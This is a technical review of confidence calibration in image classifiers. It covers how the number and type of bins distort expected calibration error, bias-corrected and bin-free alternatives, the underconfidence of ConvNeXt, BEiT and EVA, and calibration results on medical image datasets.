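Temperature scaling again changed the comparison. After Tu and colleagues fitted a temperature on half of ImageNet's validation set, CLIP models without further training were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy. The same scaling also improved CLIP's calibration on ImageNet-A, but it did not clearly help the other groups there. A single temperature may therefore correct much of the CLIP overconfidence that Vishniakov and colleagues measured.

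Other comparisons suggest that the choice between convolutions and attention does not by itself explain differences in calibration. Pinto and colleagues report ECEs of 0.014 for ViT-B/16 and 0.084 for Swin-B, although both are transformers of nearly the same size. When Hesse and colleagues matched recent convolutional networks and transformers by size, their average calibration errors were almost equal, at 0.0048 and 0.0046.

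How the test images are preprocessed can matter as much as the choice of model family. Pinto and colleagues repeated their measurements with the same weights but a different preprocessing procedure. The accuracy of BiT-R50x1 rose from 74.03% to 80.05% and its ECE fell from 0.035 to 0.016, while the ECE of BiT-R101x3 fell from 0.076 to 0.038.

The evidence since 2021 therefore favours training over architecture as the main influence on raw ECE, though it doesn't rule architecture out. Newer training methods may also have shifted the error from overconfidence to underconfidence. Vishniakov and colleagues describe their supervised models as slightly underconfident, and *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) examines the same shift in ConvNeXt and in the newer transformer families BEiT and EVA.

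## The same ResNets ranked both ways by changing the number of bins

Among the BiT ResNets on ImageNet, the larger and longer-trained networks made fewer mistakes but had a slightly higher ECE after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues got this result with 100 bins, each holding 400 of the 40,000 test images. They then recalculated ECE from the same predictions with 15 bins and with 5,000. ECE was nearly linear in classification error each time, but the more accurate networks had higher ECE with 15 or 100 bins and lower ECE with 5,000.

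The ranking can change with the number of bins because binned ECE only estimates the true calibration error. The true error compares confidence with accuracy at every exact level of confidence, and no finite test set has enough images for that. Wide bins make the estimate too low, and sparsely filled bins make it too high.

### Gaps that cancel in a wide bin

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) gives an extreme example of how the number of bins can change ECE. A two-class network classifies 1,000 images. It gets 450 wrong, all with confidence 0.52, and 550 right, all with confidence 0.58. With ten bins of equal width, all the images fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where average confidence is 0.553 and accuracy is 0.55, so ECE is 0.003. With 20 bins, a boundary at 0.55 separates the two groups, and ECE is 0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.42 = 0.465.

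In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error can never exceed the true one, because averaging within a bin can cancel gaps between confidence and accuracy but can't create them. They also showed that for any fixed set of bins, there is some dataset on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

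They then looked for hidden error in a real network, a recalibrated VGG-16 with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Its calibration error was around 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. (These figures are root-mean-square gaps, so they aren't directly comparable with ECE.) They interpreted the increase as miscalibration that had been hidden with 15 bins. However, more bins also add noise, so part of such an increase may not be miscalibration unless the estimate corrects for noise.

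### Noise that counts as error

If a perfectly calibrated network assigns confidence 0.75 to each of the eight images in a bin, six of the predictions are right on average, but exactly six are right only 31% of the time. If five or seven are right, accuracy in the bin is 0.625 or 0.875, and the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.125. Because ECE ignores the sign of the gap, the average gap over many such bins is 0.117, although the true gap is zero. With 400 images in the bin, the average gap is 0.017.

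The noise also depends on accuracy. Minderer and colleagues worked this out for the squared gap, which is easier to analyse than the absolute one. In a bin with $n_i$ images, noise raises the expected squared gap by

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\mathbb{V}[A] + \mathbb{V}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C, A]\bigr).$$

Here $A$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, $C$ is the confidence, $\mathbb{V}$ is the variance, and the covariance is positive if correct predictions in the bin tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. When all the images in a bin have the same confidence, only $\mathbb{V}[A] = a(1-a)$ is left, where $a$ is the bin's accuracy. For the bin of eight images with accuracy 0.75, the bias is 0.1875/8, or about 0.023. With 400 images it is about 0.0005.

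If accuracy is 0.90 instead, the bias for eight images is 0.09/8, or about 0.011, less than half as large. The product $a(1-a)$ is highest at an accuracy of one half and falls to zero as accuracy approaches 1, so more accurate networks have less noise in their ECE. Minderer and colleagues add that the confidence of more accurate networks is also more closely related to whether they are right, which increases the covariance and lowers the bias further. This second effect must be small with 5,000 bins, since confidence hardly varies within such narrow bins.

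Two invented networks show how this reverses a ranking. Network A gives all 40,000 images a confidence very close to 0.75 and is 75% accurate, so it is perfectly calibrated. Network B gives them all a confidence very close to 0.92 and is 90% accurate, so it is overconfident by 0.02. The table shows the ECE to expect for each.

| Bins | Images per bin | ECE of A | ECE of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2,667 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
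| 100 | 400 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 0.117 | 0.089 |

B is worse calibrated, as the first two rows show, but it looks better with 5,000 bins because its higher accuracy reduces the noise in its ECE. The BiT networks fit this pattern. Their ECEs were several times as high with 5,000 bins as with 100, so most of the 5,000-bin ECE was noise, which rises with the error rate. The ranking from 15 or 100 bins is therefore more believable.

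Even with 100 bins, ECE estimates are quite noisy. The lowest ECE that Minderer and colleagues reported for a Vision Transformer was 0.010, for ViT-B/32, which is 80.6% accurate. A perfectly calibrated network that gave half the images a confidence of 0.98 and the other half 0.65 would be 81.5% accurate, and its expected ECE with 100 bins would be about 0.012. Most or all of the ViT's measured calibration error could therefore be noise.

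### The reversal on CIFAR-100

Lu, Wu and colleagues reproduced the reversal with smaller networks in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025). They fine-tuned three MobileNetV3 and six ResNet models, all pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-100 and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. They fitted a temperature for every checkpoint on 5,000 images and measured ECE on another 5,000. They repeated the training of one MobileNet 40 times on different shares of the training set. The table gives the Spearman correlation between classification error and ECE with equal-width bins.

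| Bins | Checkpoints of one MobileNet | Checkpoints of all nine networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 20 | −0.01 | 0.65 |
| 5 | −0.28 | 0.60 |

With 2,000 bins for 5,000 images, ECE ranks the MobileNet checkpoints in nearly the same order as their error rates, which would suggest that accuracy and calibration improve together. With five bins, the more accurate checkpoints tend weakly to have higher ECE. Across the nine architectures, the same change in bins lowers the correlation between ECE and error rate but leaves it clearly positive, so the number of bins doesn't reverse every comparison. It matters most when the networks are similar and temperature scaling has already removed most of the real calibration error. This fits the results of Tao and colleagues, whose 15-bin and 100-bin rankings agreed closely before scaling and much less afterwards.

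### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Most of a trained classifier's confidences are close to 1. Nixon and colleagues point out that, as a result, with 10 or 20 equal-width bins, one or two bins determine most of the ECE, while the rest hold few images. Equal-mass bins avoid this because they are narrower where predictions are more common.

To compare equal-mass and equal-width bins, they ranked eight recalibration methods for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, using between 10 and 50 bins. The average correlation between rankings with different numbers of bins was 0.59 for equal-mass measures and 0.37 for equal-width ones. Equal-mass rankings were more consistent, but they still changed a lot with the number of bins, which many papers choose by habit. Equal-mass bins can also become so wide that they mix very different levels of confidence. Lu and colleagues found that the choice between the two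 kinds of bins made little difference.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias by simulating networks with a known calibration error and confidences matched to those of real networks, such as ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Equal-mass bins estimated the known error more accurately than equal-width bins. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated networks, and the best number of bins grew with the size of the test set.

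Their estimator chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-mass bins and keeps adding more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They reason that a network's true accuracy should not fall as its confidence rises, so a dip is probably noise. They tested how much the choice of estimator affects which recalibration method is selected for each of ten networks, using smooth curves fitted to the data as the reference. ECE with 15 equal-width bins picked the same method as the reference for three networks, and the new estimator did so for seven.

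### The classes that ECE leaves out

ECE ignores how a network divides the remaining probability among the other classes, which matters to a doctor weighing a second diagnosis. Nixon and colleagues therefore proposed applying the same calculation to every class in turn and averaging the results:

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{\text{ECE}_1 + \text{ECE}_2 + \dots + \text{ECE}_K}{K}$$

To compute $\text{ECE}_k$, one sorts all the images into bins by the probability given to class $k$, then compares the average probability in each bin with the share of its images that belong to class $k$. With many classes, nearly all these probabilities are close to zero and can dominate the average, so some versions leave out those below 0.01. Calibrating each class separately is still weaker than full calibration, which is very hard to measure with 100 or 1,000 classes because almost no two images get similar lists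 of probabilities.

Measuring calibration error with separate bins for each class can change which recalibration method looks best. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning on a Wide ResNet, fitting it both to all classes together and to each class separately. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out images. The second row of the table still uses only the predicted label's confidence, but with separate bins for each class. All figures are for ImageNet.

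| Measure | No recalibration | One histogram | One histogram per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| ECE by class | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Fitting one histogram per class gives a worse ordinary ECE than doing nothing, but it is the best of the three options by the class-wise measure. Each recalibration method does well on the measure that resembles it. The class-wise figures may also be noisy, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. That leaves only a handful in each bin, so noise may account for much of an error of 0.156.

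They then ranked the eight recalibration methods by 32 measures, formed by combining five choices such as the type of bin and whether to square the gaps. Temperature scaling came first on four measures, including ordinary ECE, and as low as seventh on others. A version of histogram binning came first on one equal-mass measure and last on another that differed only in squaring the gaps instead of taking absolute values. If a paper reports only one measure, which method comes first may depend on the measure chosen.

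### A constant confidence that beats temperature scaling

A more basic problem is that a network can get a very low ECE by discarding useful information. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, show this with a deliberately trivial method. They measure a network's accuracy on held-out images and use that one number as the confidence for every prediction. They leave the predicted labels unchanged and divide the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

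They tested this on a popular pretrained ViT, with 10,000 ImageNet validation images for recalibration and 40,000 for testing.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14 | 9.42 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | infinite | 0.241 |
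| Constant confidence | 85.14 | 0.18 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

The constant confidence has by far the lowest ECE, and checking accuracy wouldn't expose the problem because accuracy is unchanged. A clinic couldn't use these confidences to choose which images a doctor sees. Every image has a confidence of about 0.85, so any threshold would send either all the images or none.

It shows up in both cross-entropy and the Brier score. When the network is wrong, which happens on 14.86% of the images, the true class gets a probability of only 0.1486/999, or about 0.00015. The cross-entropy on each of these images is 8.8, and together they contribute about 1.31 of the total of 1.447. The infinite cross-entropy values occur because histogram binning and isotonic regression can give the true class a probability of exactly zero.

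To describe this kind of failure, Lu and colleagues call a measure truthful if a predictor that reports the true probabilities always gets the best expected score. Binned ECE is not truthful. Suppose a two-class problem has 1,000 images whose true probabilities of belonging to the first class are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A predictor that reports every probability correctly fills all 15 bins and has an expected ECE of about 0.038 from noise alone, while one that reports 0.5 for every image uses a single bin and has an expected ECE of only about 0.010.

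### Measures without a choice of bins

Lu and colleagues' correction keeps the bins but adds up a different quantity from each one. For each class, it sums the differences between probability and outcome in a bin, squares that sum and divides by the square of the total number of images. Each image then adds the same expected amount of noise whichever bin it falls in, so using more bins doesn't inflate the result. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) had introduced the first fully truthful measure of this kind, for two-class problems.

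On the MobileNet checkpoints, the class-wise version had a correlation with classification error of 0.99 with 2,000 bins and 0.88 with five, so the ranking no longer reversed. The paper proves that for a calibrated network, the expected value of this measure is the Brier score divided by the number of images and the number of classes. Temperature scaling had left the checkpoints nearly calibrated, so the measure ranked them mostly by their Brier scores. Ranking by Brier score is a sensible way to choose a network, but a network with a lower score isn't necessarily better calibrated. A truthful version for the top label alone was less stable, with its correlation falling from 1.00 to 0.27.

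Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, build on the method that Berta's group had used to follow ResNet-18 through training, which takes calibration error as the loss that recalibration removes. That method worked for squared error and cross-entropy, and V-ECE extends it to the absolute gaps in ECE. In the two-class case, the estimator works as follows:

1. Fit a recalibration method on four fifths of the test set.
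2. For each image in the remaining fifth, use the method to predict whether the stated probability is too low or too high.
3. Record the outcome minus the stated probability if the prediction was "too low", and the reverse if it was "too high".
4. Repeat for the other fifths and average.

If a probability of 0.8 should have been 0.7, the recorded value averages 0.1 when the method correctly predicts that the probability is too high, and −0.1 when it gets the direction wrong. If the network is calibrated, the average is zero whatever the method predicts. Noise therefore can't push the expected result above the true error, and a poor recalibration method can only make it too low. The same procedure can separate overconfidence from underconfidence.

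Berta's group tested V-ECE on 176 two-class and 168 multi-class classifiers. They replaced the real labels with random ones drawn from known probabilities, so they knew the true calibration error. In the multi-class tests, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators and typically recovered 72% of the true error when it was measured in absolute gaps. The two-class results are more relevant to top-label calibration, which also has only two outcomes, right or wrong. In those tests, V-ECE did no better than ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins at estimating absolute gaps, and estimators that fit and measure on the same data ranked the classifiers better than V-ECE did. All the classifiers used tabular data with at most 26 classes, so V-ECE's value for ImageNet networks is still unknown.

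A simpler method needs neither bins nor a recalibration model. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the predictions by their stated probability $Z$ and multiply the error of each one by the error of the next:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(Y_i - Z_i)(Y_{i+1} - Z_{i+1})$$

The outcome $Y$ is 1 or 0, and the error is $Y$ minus the stated probability. Two neighbours have almost the same stated probability, so if the network is overconfident by 0.1 at that level, both errors average −0.1. Because the noise in the two outcomes is independent, the product of the errors then averages 0.01, the squared gap. If the network is calibrated, the product averages zero.

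The expected result never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and is close to it unless the gap changes rapidly from one confidence level to the next. Some such condition is necessary because, according to a proof Chatterjee and Barber cite, no estimator can be accurate for every possible dataset, however many examples it has. In simulations and in tests on four models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, their measure was closer to the reference values than binned estimates were. They didn't test it on images, and the reference for the reviews was itself a corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews.

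Cross-entropy and the Brier score need no bins, but both depend heavily on accuracy. Minderer and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to each score against classification error and compared how far each network lay above or below the line. The relationships between families were largely the same as with ECE, and the largest ViT and MLP-Mixer models usually remained Pareto-optimal. Their conclusions about families are therefore much more reliable than the trend among the BiT networks.

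### What to report when comparing two classifiers

A comparison first needs each network's accuracy and either its cross-entropy or its Brier score, measured on the same test images. Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting such a score beside ECE, and their example of a constant confidence shows why. Reporting all the figures before and after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on separate images, shows how much of the difference between the networks this single parameter can remove.

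ECE is still worth reporting, because users can understand its units. It should be reported with the type of bin, the number of bins and the number of test images, and preferably for several numbers of bins. If the order of the two networks changes with the number of bins, the comparison doesn't show which is better calibrated. A comparison should also include a reliability diagram or the signed gap, and anyone who will use the probabilities of classes other than the predicted one needs a class-wise measure as well.

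Simulation can show how much of a network's ECE is noise. Each run keeps the network's confidences, marks each prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, and recalculates ECE. The average over many runs is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated network with those confidences would get. To compare two networks, one can resample the test images many times and calculate the difference in ECE on each sample. This shows how uncertain the difference is but doesn't remove the bias from binning.

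Vasilev and D'yakonov tested VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100. With 15 bins and 5,000 images, noise alone would give a calibrated network an ECE of at most about 2.2%. Before temperature scaling, both networks have ECEs far above that. Afterward, their ECEs differ by only 0.4 percentage points, which is too little to tell which network is better calibrated.

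## ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA: higher accuracy with too little confidence, and a different order on medical images

In 2021 Minderer and colleagues found that the most accurate ImageNet families were also among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner tested newer networks in *Beyond Overconfidence* and found that ECE had risen along with accuracy. The newer networks had too little confidence instead of too much.

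### Six pretrained models on ImageNet

Hekler and colleagues compared trained networks of three older designs with three newer ones, all from timm, a public library of image models. BEiT and EVA are transformers whose training begins with masked image modelling, in which a network learns to predict the hidden parts of a picture without labels. ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k are two names for the same large image collection.

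| Group | Network | Design | Training before ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | ResNet-50 | Convolutional | None |
| Older | ViT-B/16 | Transformer | ImageNet-21k |
| Older | Swin-S3-B | Transformer | None |
| Newer | ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | ImageNet-22k |
| Newer | BEiT-B/16 | Transformer | ImageNet-22k, first masked and then with labels |
| Newer | EVA-S/14 | Transformer | ImageNet-22k, masked |

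They used a tenth of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for recalibration and measured ECE on the rest with 15 equal-mass bins.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 81.8 | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.2 | 0.094 | 0.016 |

Reliability diagrams showed that ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were underconfident. If ConvNeXt's confidence was too low at every level, its average confidence was about 0.77. A user would then expect about 23% of its predictions to be wrong, but only about 14% were.

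The result held with 25 and 50 bins. It also can't be noise, since with 3,000 images in each of the 15 bins, a calibrated network would have had an ECE of only about 0.005.

Hekler and colleagues describe a growing trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but six networks, with one trained copy of each, are weak evidence for a general trend. Across the 326 ImageNet models that Hesse and colleagues measured, more accurate models tended to have slightly lower calibration error, though the correlation was not statistically significant. Temperature scaling also removes the trade-off between ConvNeXt and ViT, leaving ConvNeXt both more accurate and better calibrated. Swin was the exception among the six, as temperature scaling hardly changed its ECE.

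Hekler and colleagues suggest that too little confidence may be preferable to too much in medicine. It leads to fewer unexpected errors, but it also creates work for doctors. Suppose a clinic accepts predictions with confidence of at least 0.90, and a network assigns 0.85 to a group of images that it classifies correctly 94% of the time. All of those images go to a doctor, although the network's labels are accurate enough to meet the clinic's standard.

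### Why ECE falls as the images get worse

Hekler and colleagues also tested the six networks on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-C supplied 95 of them, with 19 kinds of damage at five strengths each, and the other two were ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. As the damage in ImageNet-C increased, every network became less accurate, but ECE rose in the older networks and fell in the newer ones.

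This can happen even if the newer networks react no better to damage. Damage usually lowers confidence less than it lowers accuracy. In the invented example below, a blur lowers the accuracy of each of two networks by 15 percentage points and its average confidence by 9 points.

| Network | Images | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | Clean | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 |
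| Underconfident | Blurred | 0.71 | 0.68 | −0.03 |
| Overconfident | Clean | 0.82 | 0.86 | +0.04 |
| Overconfident | Blurred | 0.67 | 0.77 | +0.10 |

Blur shifts both networks toward overconfidence, which brings the first closer to calibration and takes the second further from it. With enough blur, the first network would become overconfident too. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was underconfident on clean pictures, showed the same fall in ECE in 2021.

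On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older ones. The starting point doesn't fully explain this difference. Hekler and colleagues found that confidence rose less relative to accuracy in the newer networks, so these networks were somewhat more robust to the shift. On ImageNet-A, ConvNeXt was still underconfident and its ECE was slightly lower than on ordinary ImageNet, while calibration in the older networks became much worse. ImageNet-A was designed to be hard for ResNet-50, but that doesn't explain the results of ViT and Swin.

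A network whose confidence is too low on clean images can thus have about the right confidence on damaged ones. This is one reason a temperature fitted on clean images can make calibration worse under distribution shift.

### How label smoothing and mixup lower confidence

Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization as possible causes of the underconfidence. They did not separate the effects of these factors, which they note would take many new training runs. Two common training techniques, label smoothing and mixup, are plausible causes because both train a network towards targets below 1.

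Label smoothing replaces the usual target $y$, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, with

$$y^{\text{LS}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,y + \varepsilon u,$$

where $u$ is a fixed distribution over the classes, usually an equal share for each. With 1,000 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the target for the true class is 0.9 + 0.1/1,000 = 0.9001, and the target for each other class is 0.0001.

The loss on a training image is now lowest when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9001, a margin of $\log(0.9001/0.0001) \approx 9.1$. If the network raises that probability to 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly, the smoothed loss rises from 1.015 to 1.159, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would fall from 0.105 to 0.010. Label smoothing therefore removes the reduction in loss that keeps logits growing after a network has fitted its training images.

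In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) studied linear classifiers trained with label smoothing or similar penalties on the logits. These penalties make the training logits cluster around a finite value, while the test logits spread more widely around it.

Introducing the penalty abruptly changed the direction of the weights. Changing its strength after that had little further effect on their direction but a large effect on their length. Two strengths of smoothing can therefore give nearly the same accuracy but very different confidence. The exact result requires Gaussian data or a quadratic loss, although Beck and colleagues found roughly the same behaviour in simulations with other data.

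Mixup trains a network on blends of two pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.7 and the pictures show a cat and a dog, the target is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Adding label smoothing of 0.1 with 1,000 classes lowers the target for "cat" to 0.6301. A related technique, CutMix, pastes a patch of one picture onto the other and splits the label in proportion to their areas in the combined image.

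*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows that mixup pulls the labels towards the average label of the training set. If all classes are equally common, that average gives each class an equal share, so mixup includes a form of label smoothing. A sufficiently flexible network could still have 0.7 confidence on a blended image and 0.99 on an ordinary photograph, so experiments are needed to show whether mixup lowers confidence on ordinary pictures.

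The smoothing target alone is also too high to explain ConvNeXt's underconfidence. If ConvNeXt had a confidence of 0.9001 on every test image, it would be slightly overconfident, because its accuracy is 86.2%. Its average confidence was about 0.77, so it fell well short of the target on many images. Hard test images would account for some of this gap, and mixup or other augmentation might account for more.

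### The same architecture under different recipes

Label smoothing and mixup looked like improvements in early calibration studies. *On Mixup Training* (2019) compared both with ordinary training on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and a ResNeXt-101. Label smoothing noticeably reduced calibration error and overconfidence. Mixup did better than label smoothing on the ResNeXt-101 but not on the ResNet-50, and it was about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the other methods. Lowering the networks' confidence helped because they had been overconfident.

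*Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) gives figures for mixup on two ResNets and three datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The ECEs in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | Ordinary, after scaling | Mixup, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 3.75 | 2.86 | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 3.61 | 6.87 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
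| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 13.59 | 8.68 | 2.93 | 2.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-101 | 12.94 | 8.92 | 2.63 | 3.69 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 3.18 | 1.92 | 3.18 | 1.92 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 3.50 | 2.41 | 3.50 | 1.97 |

Mixup lowered raw ECE in five of the six cases. In the sixth, ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, it nearly doubled ECE to 6.87% while accuracy rose from 94.46% to 95.50%. With an error rate of 4.50%, overconfidence can add at most 4.50 points to that network's ECE, so at least 2.37 points must come from underconfidence. After temperature scaling, mixup was better in three cases and worse in three.

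*Co-Mixup* (2021) found larger swings. Ordinary training gave overconfident networks, while networks trained with mixup tended to be underconfident.

| Dataset | ECE, ordinary training (%) | ECE, mixup (%) | ECE, CutMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 5.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4.5 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet | 5.9 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

On CIFAR-100, mixup lowered ECE in *Beyond One-Hot Labels* and more than quadrupled it in *Co-Mixup*. The networks' ECE without mixup probably explains much of the difference. If a network has an ECE of 13.59% from overconfidence, its confidence can fall much further before it becomes underconfident than if its ECE is 3.9%.

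For recent ImageNet models, the closest thing to an ablation is comparing published versions of the same architecture. Chidambaram and Ge's constant-confidence experiment used a ViT-B/16 that, like the one Hekler and colleagues tested, was first trained on the larger ImageNet collection. Temperature scaling raised its confidence, so it was underconfident. Vishniakov and colleagues measured another ViT-B/16, trained with the DeiT3 recipe, and a ConvNeXt-B.

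| Architecture | Measured by | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Hekler and colleagues | 81.8 | 0.038 |
| ViT-B/16 | Vishniakov and colleagues | 85.5 | 0.043 |
| ViT-B/16 | Chidambaram and Ge | 85.1 | 0.094 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Vishniakov and colleagues | 85.5 | 0.025 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Hekler and colleagues | 86.2 | 0.094 |

One trained version of ViT-B/16, which Hekler and colleagues count among the older designs, has the same ECE as their ConvNeXt. Another trained version of ConvNeXt-B is about as accurate as theirs but has roughly a quarter of the ECE. The studies used different kinds of bins, but the choice of bins doesn't change the ECE of a network that is underconfident at every confidence level. Architecture therefore can't determine whether a recent network is badly underconfident.

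The training recipe is the more likely cause, though the table doesn't show which part of it is responsible. The library's name for Chidambaram and Ge's ViT includes "augreg2", which refers to augmentation and regularization. Its recipe may differ from the older one in several ways, and image preparation may also differ between the studies.

Newer training recipes can improve calibration. Hesse and colleagues tested a modern recipe that combines stronger augmentation with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. On the same 19 architectures, standard training gave an average calibration error of 0.0044. The modern recipe gave a lower average error when run for 300 or 600 epochs, and a higher one when run for 100. However, Chidambaram and Ge measured an ECE of 0.087 for a ResNet-50 trained with the 600-epoch recipe, so a favourable average can include networks that need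 correction.

Pretraining without labels, as in BEiT and EVA, is another possible cause. Hesse and colleagues compared 25 networks pretrained this way with ordinary versions of the same architectures. The networks pretrained without labels had a higher average calibration error (0.0045 versus 0.0034), but the difference was not statistically significant. One of the most accurate models, a ConvNeXtV2-B pretrained without labels, had a calibration error of 0.0023, almost as low as an ordinary ResNet-50's 0.0021.

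### Four medical datasets

Medical image datasets are much smaller than ImageNet and have few classes, often of unequal size. Hekler and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison on four of them, using ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT.

| Images | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
| Chest X-rays of children | Over 5,500 | Pneumonia or not |
| Close-up images of skin lesions | 10,015 | Seven types of lesion |
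| Retinal scans | 109,309 | Four diagnostic classes |

All four networks started from their ImageNet weights. Hekler and colleagues gave each one a new final layer and trained only that layer for several epochs. They then trained the whole network, with lower learning rates for the early layers.

On every dataset, the two convolutional networks were more accurate and had lower ECE than the two transformers. So the older ResNet beat BEiT on both measures, although BEiT is from the newer generation of ImageNet models. Hekler and colleagues give three reasons for this: convolutional networks detect patterns at several scales, their ImageNet training transfers well to edges and textures, and their focus on local detail suits standardized medical images.

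None of the experiments tests that explanation. The convolutional networks' lower ECE could also come partly from their higher accuracy. Hekler and colleagues also tuned the training settings for accuracy, which may have affected the confidence of the two kinds of network differently. The breast dataset is small enough for a few images to change the result, but the same order on all four datasets is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

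When the skin images were damaged in 15 ways, including black corners and stray characters like those in clinical pictures, ECE rose along with the error rate in all four networks. On ImageNet, by contrast, the ECE of ConvNeXt and BEiT had fallen as the images got worse. ConvNeXt still had the lowest error and ECE on the damaged skin images, and BEiT's ECE increased the least.

Hekler and colleagues conclude that the behaviour on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on many similar images, rather than from the architectures. Comparing published copies of ViT and ConvNeXt supports the general point about training, but the skin experiment can't isolate the effect of pretraining because the final stage of training and the type of image changed at the same time.

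### Brain scans and cervical cells

Later medical studies also found underconfidence, but they don't consistently favour convolutional networks. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) compared a ResNet-50 with a ViT-B/16 on brain tumour scans. Both were mildly underconfident, with an ECE of 0.072 for the ResNet and 0.066 for the ViT. Temperature scaling, with temperatures averaging 0.62, reduced these to 0.016 and 0.020. This reversed the models' order, but the gaps before and after scaling are too small to guide a choice between them.

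*Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) found much stronger underconfidence on microscope images of cervical cells. For two transformers, the fitted temperature was about 0.25 in all five rounds of cross-validation. With two classes, a temperature of 0.25 would raise a confidence of 0.70 to 0.97. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, needed a milder correction, with temperatures between 0.25 and 0.533 and an average of 0.401. The search allowed no temperature below 0.25, so the transformers may have needed an even stronger correction. Each round used only a small set of images to fit the temperature, which may be why DenseNet's varied so much.

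Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, trained six architectures on a public collection of 7,216 brain scans, each labelled as one of three tumour types or as no tumour. EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny are convolutional. The other four are transformers, including DINOv2-L, pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images, and MedSigLIP, pretrained on medical images paired with text. Asare trained all six with label smoothing of 0.1 and fitted each model's temperature on validation images. The table shows results on the 1,600 test images.

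| Network | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Cross-entropy before | Cross-entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.578 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.228 | 0.262 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 0.626 | 0.058 | 0.035 | 0.233 | 0.244 |
| Swin-V2-S | 0.622 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.253 | 0.277 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.640 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.232 | 0.234 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.590 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 0.245 | 0.276 |
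| MedSigLIP-448 | 0.578 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.234 | 0.270 |

Across all runs, including three additional ones with other image sizes or settings, the temperatures ranged from 0.58 to 0.68. Label smoothing should lead to temperatures close to these. With four classes and smoothing of 0.1, the target for the true class is 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925. A temperature of 0.58 raises that to 0.994, and a temperature of 0.68 raises it to 0.985. The networks' validation accuracy was between 98.3% and 99.4%, so these temperatures bring a confidence of 0.925 roughly up to the accuracy.

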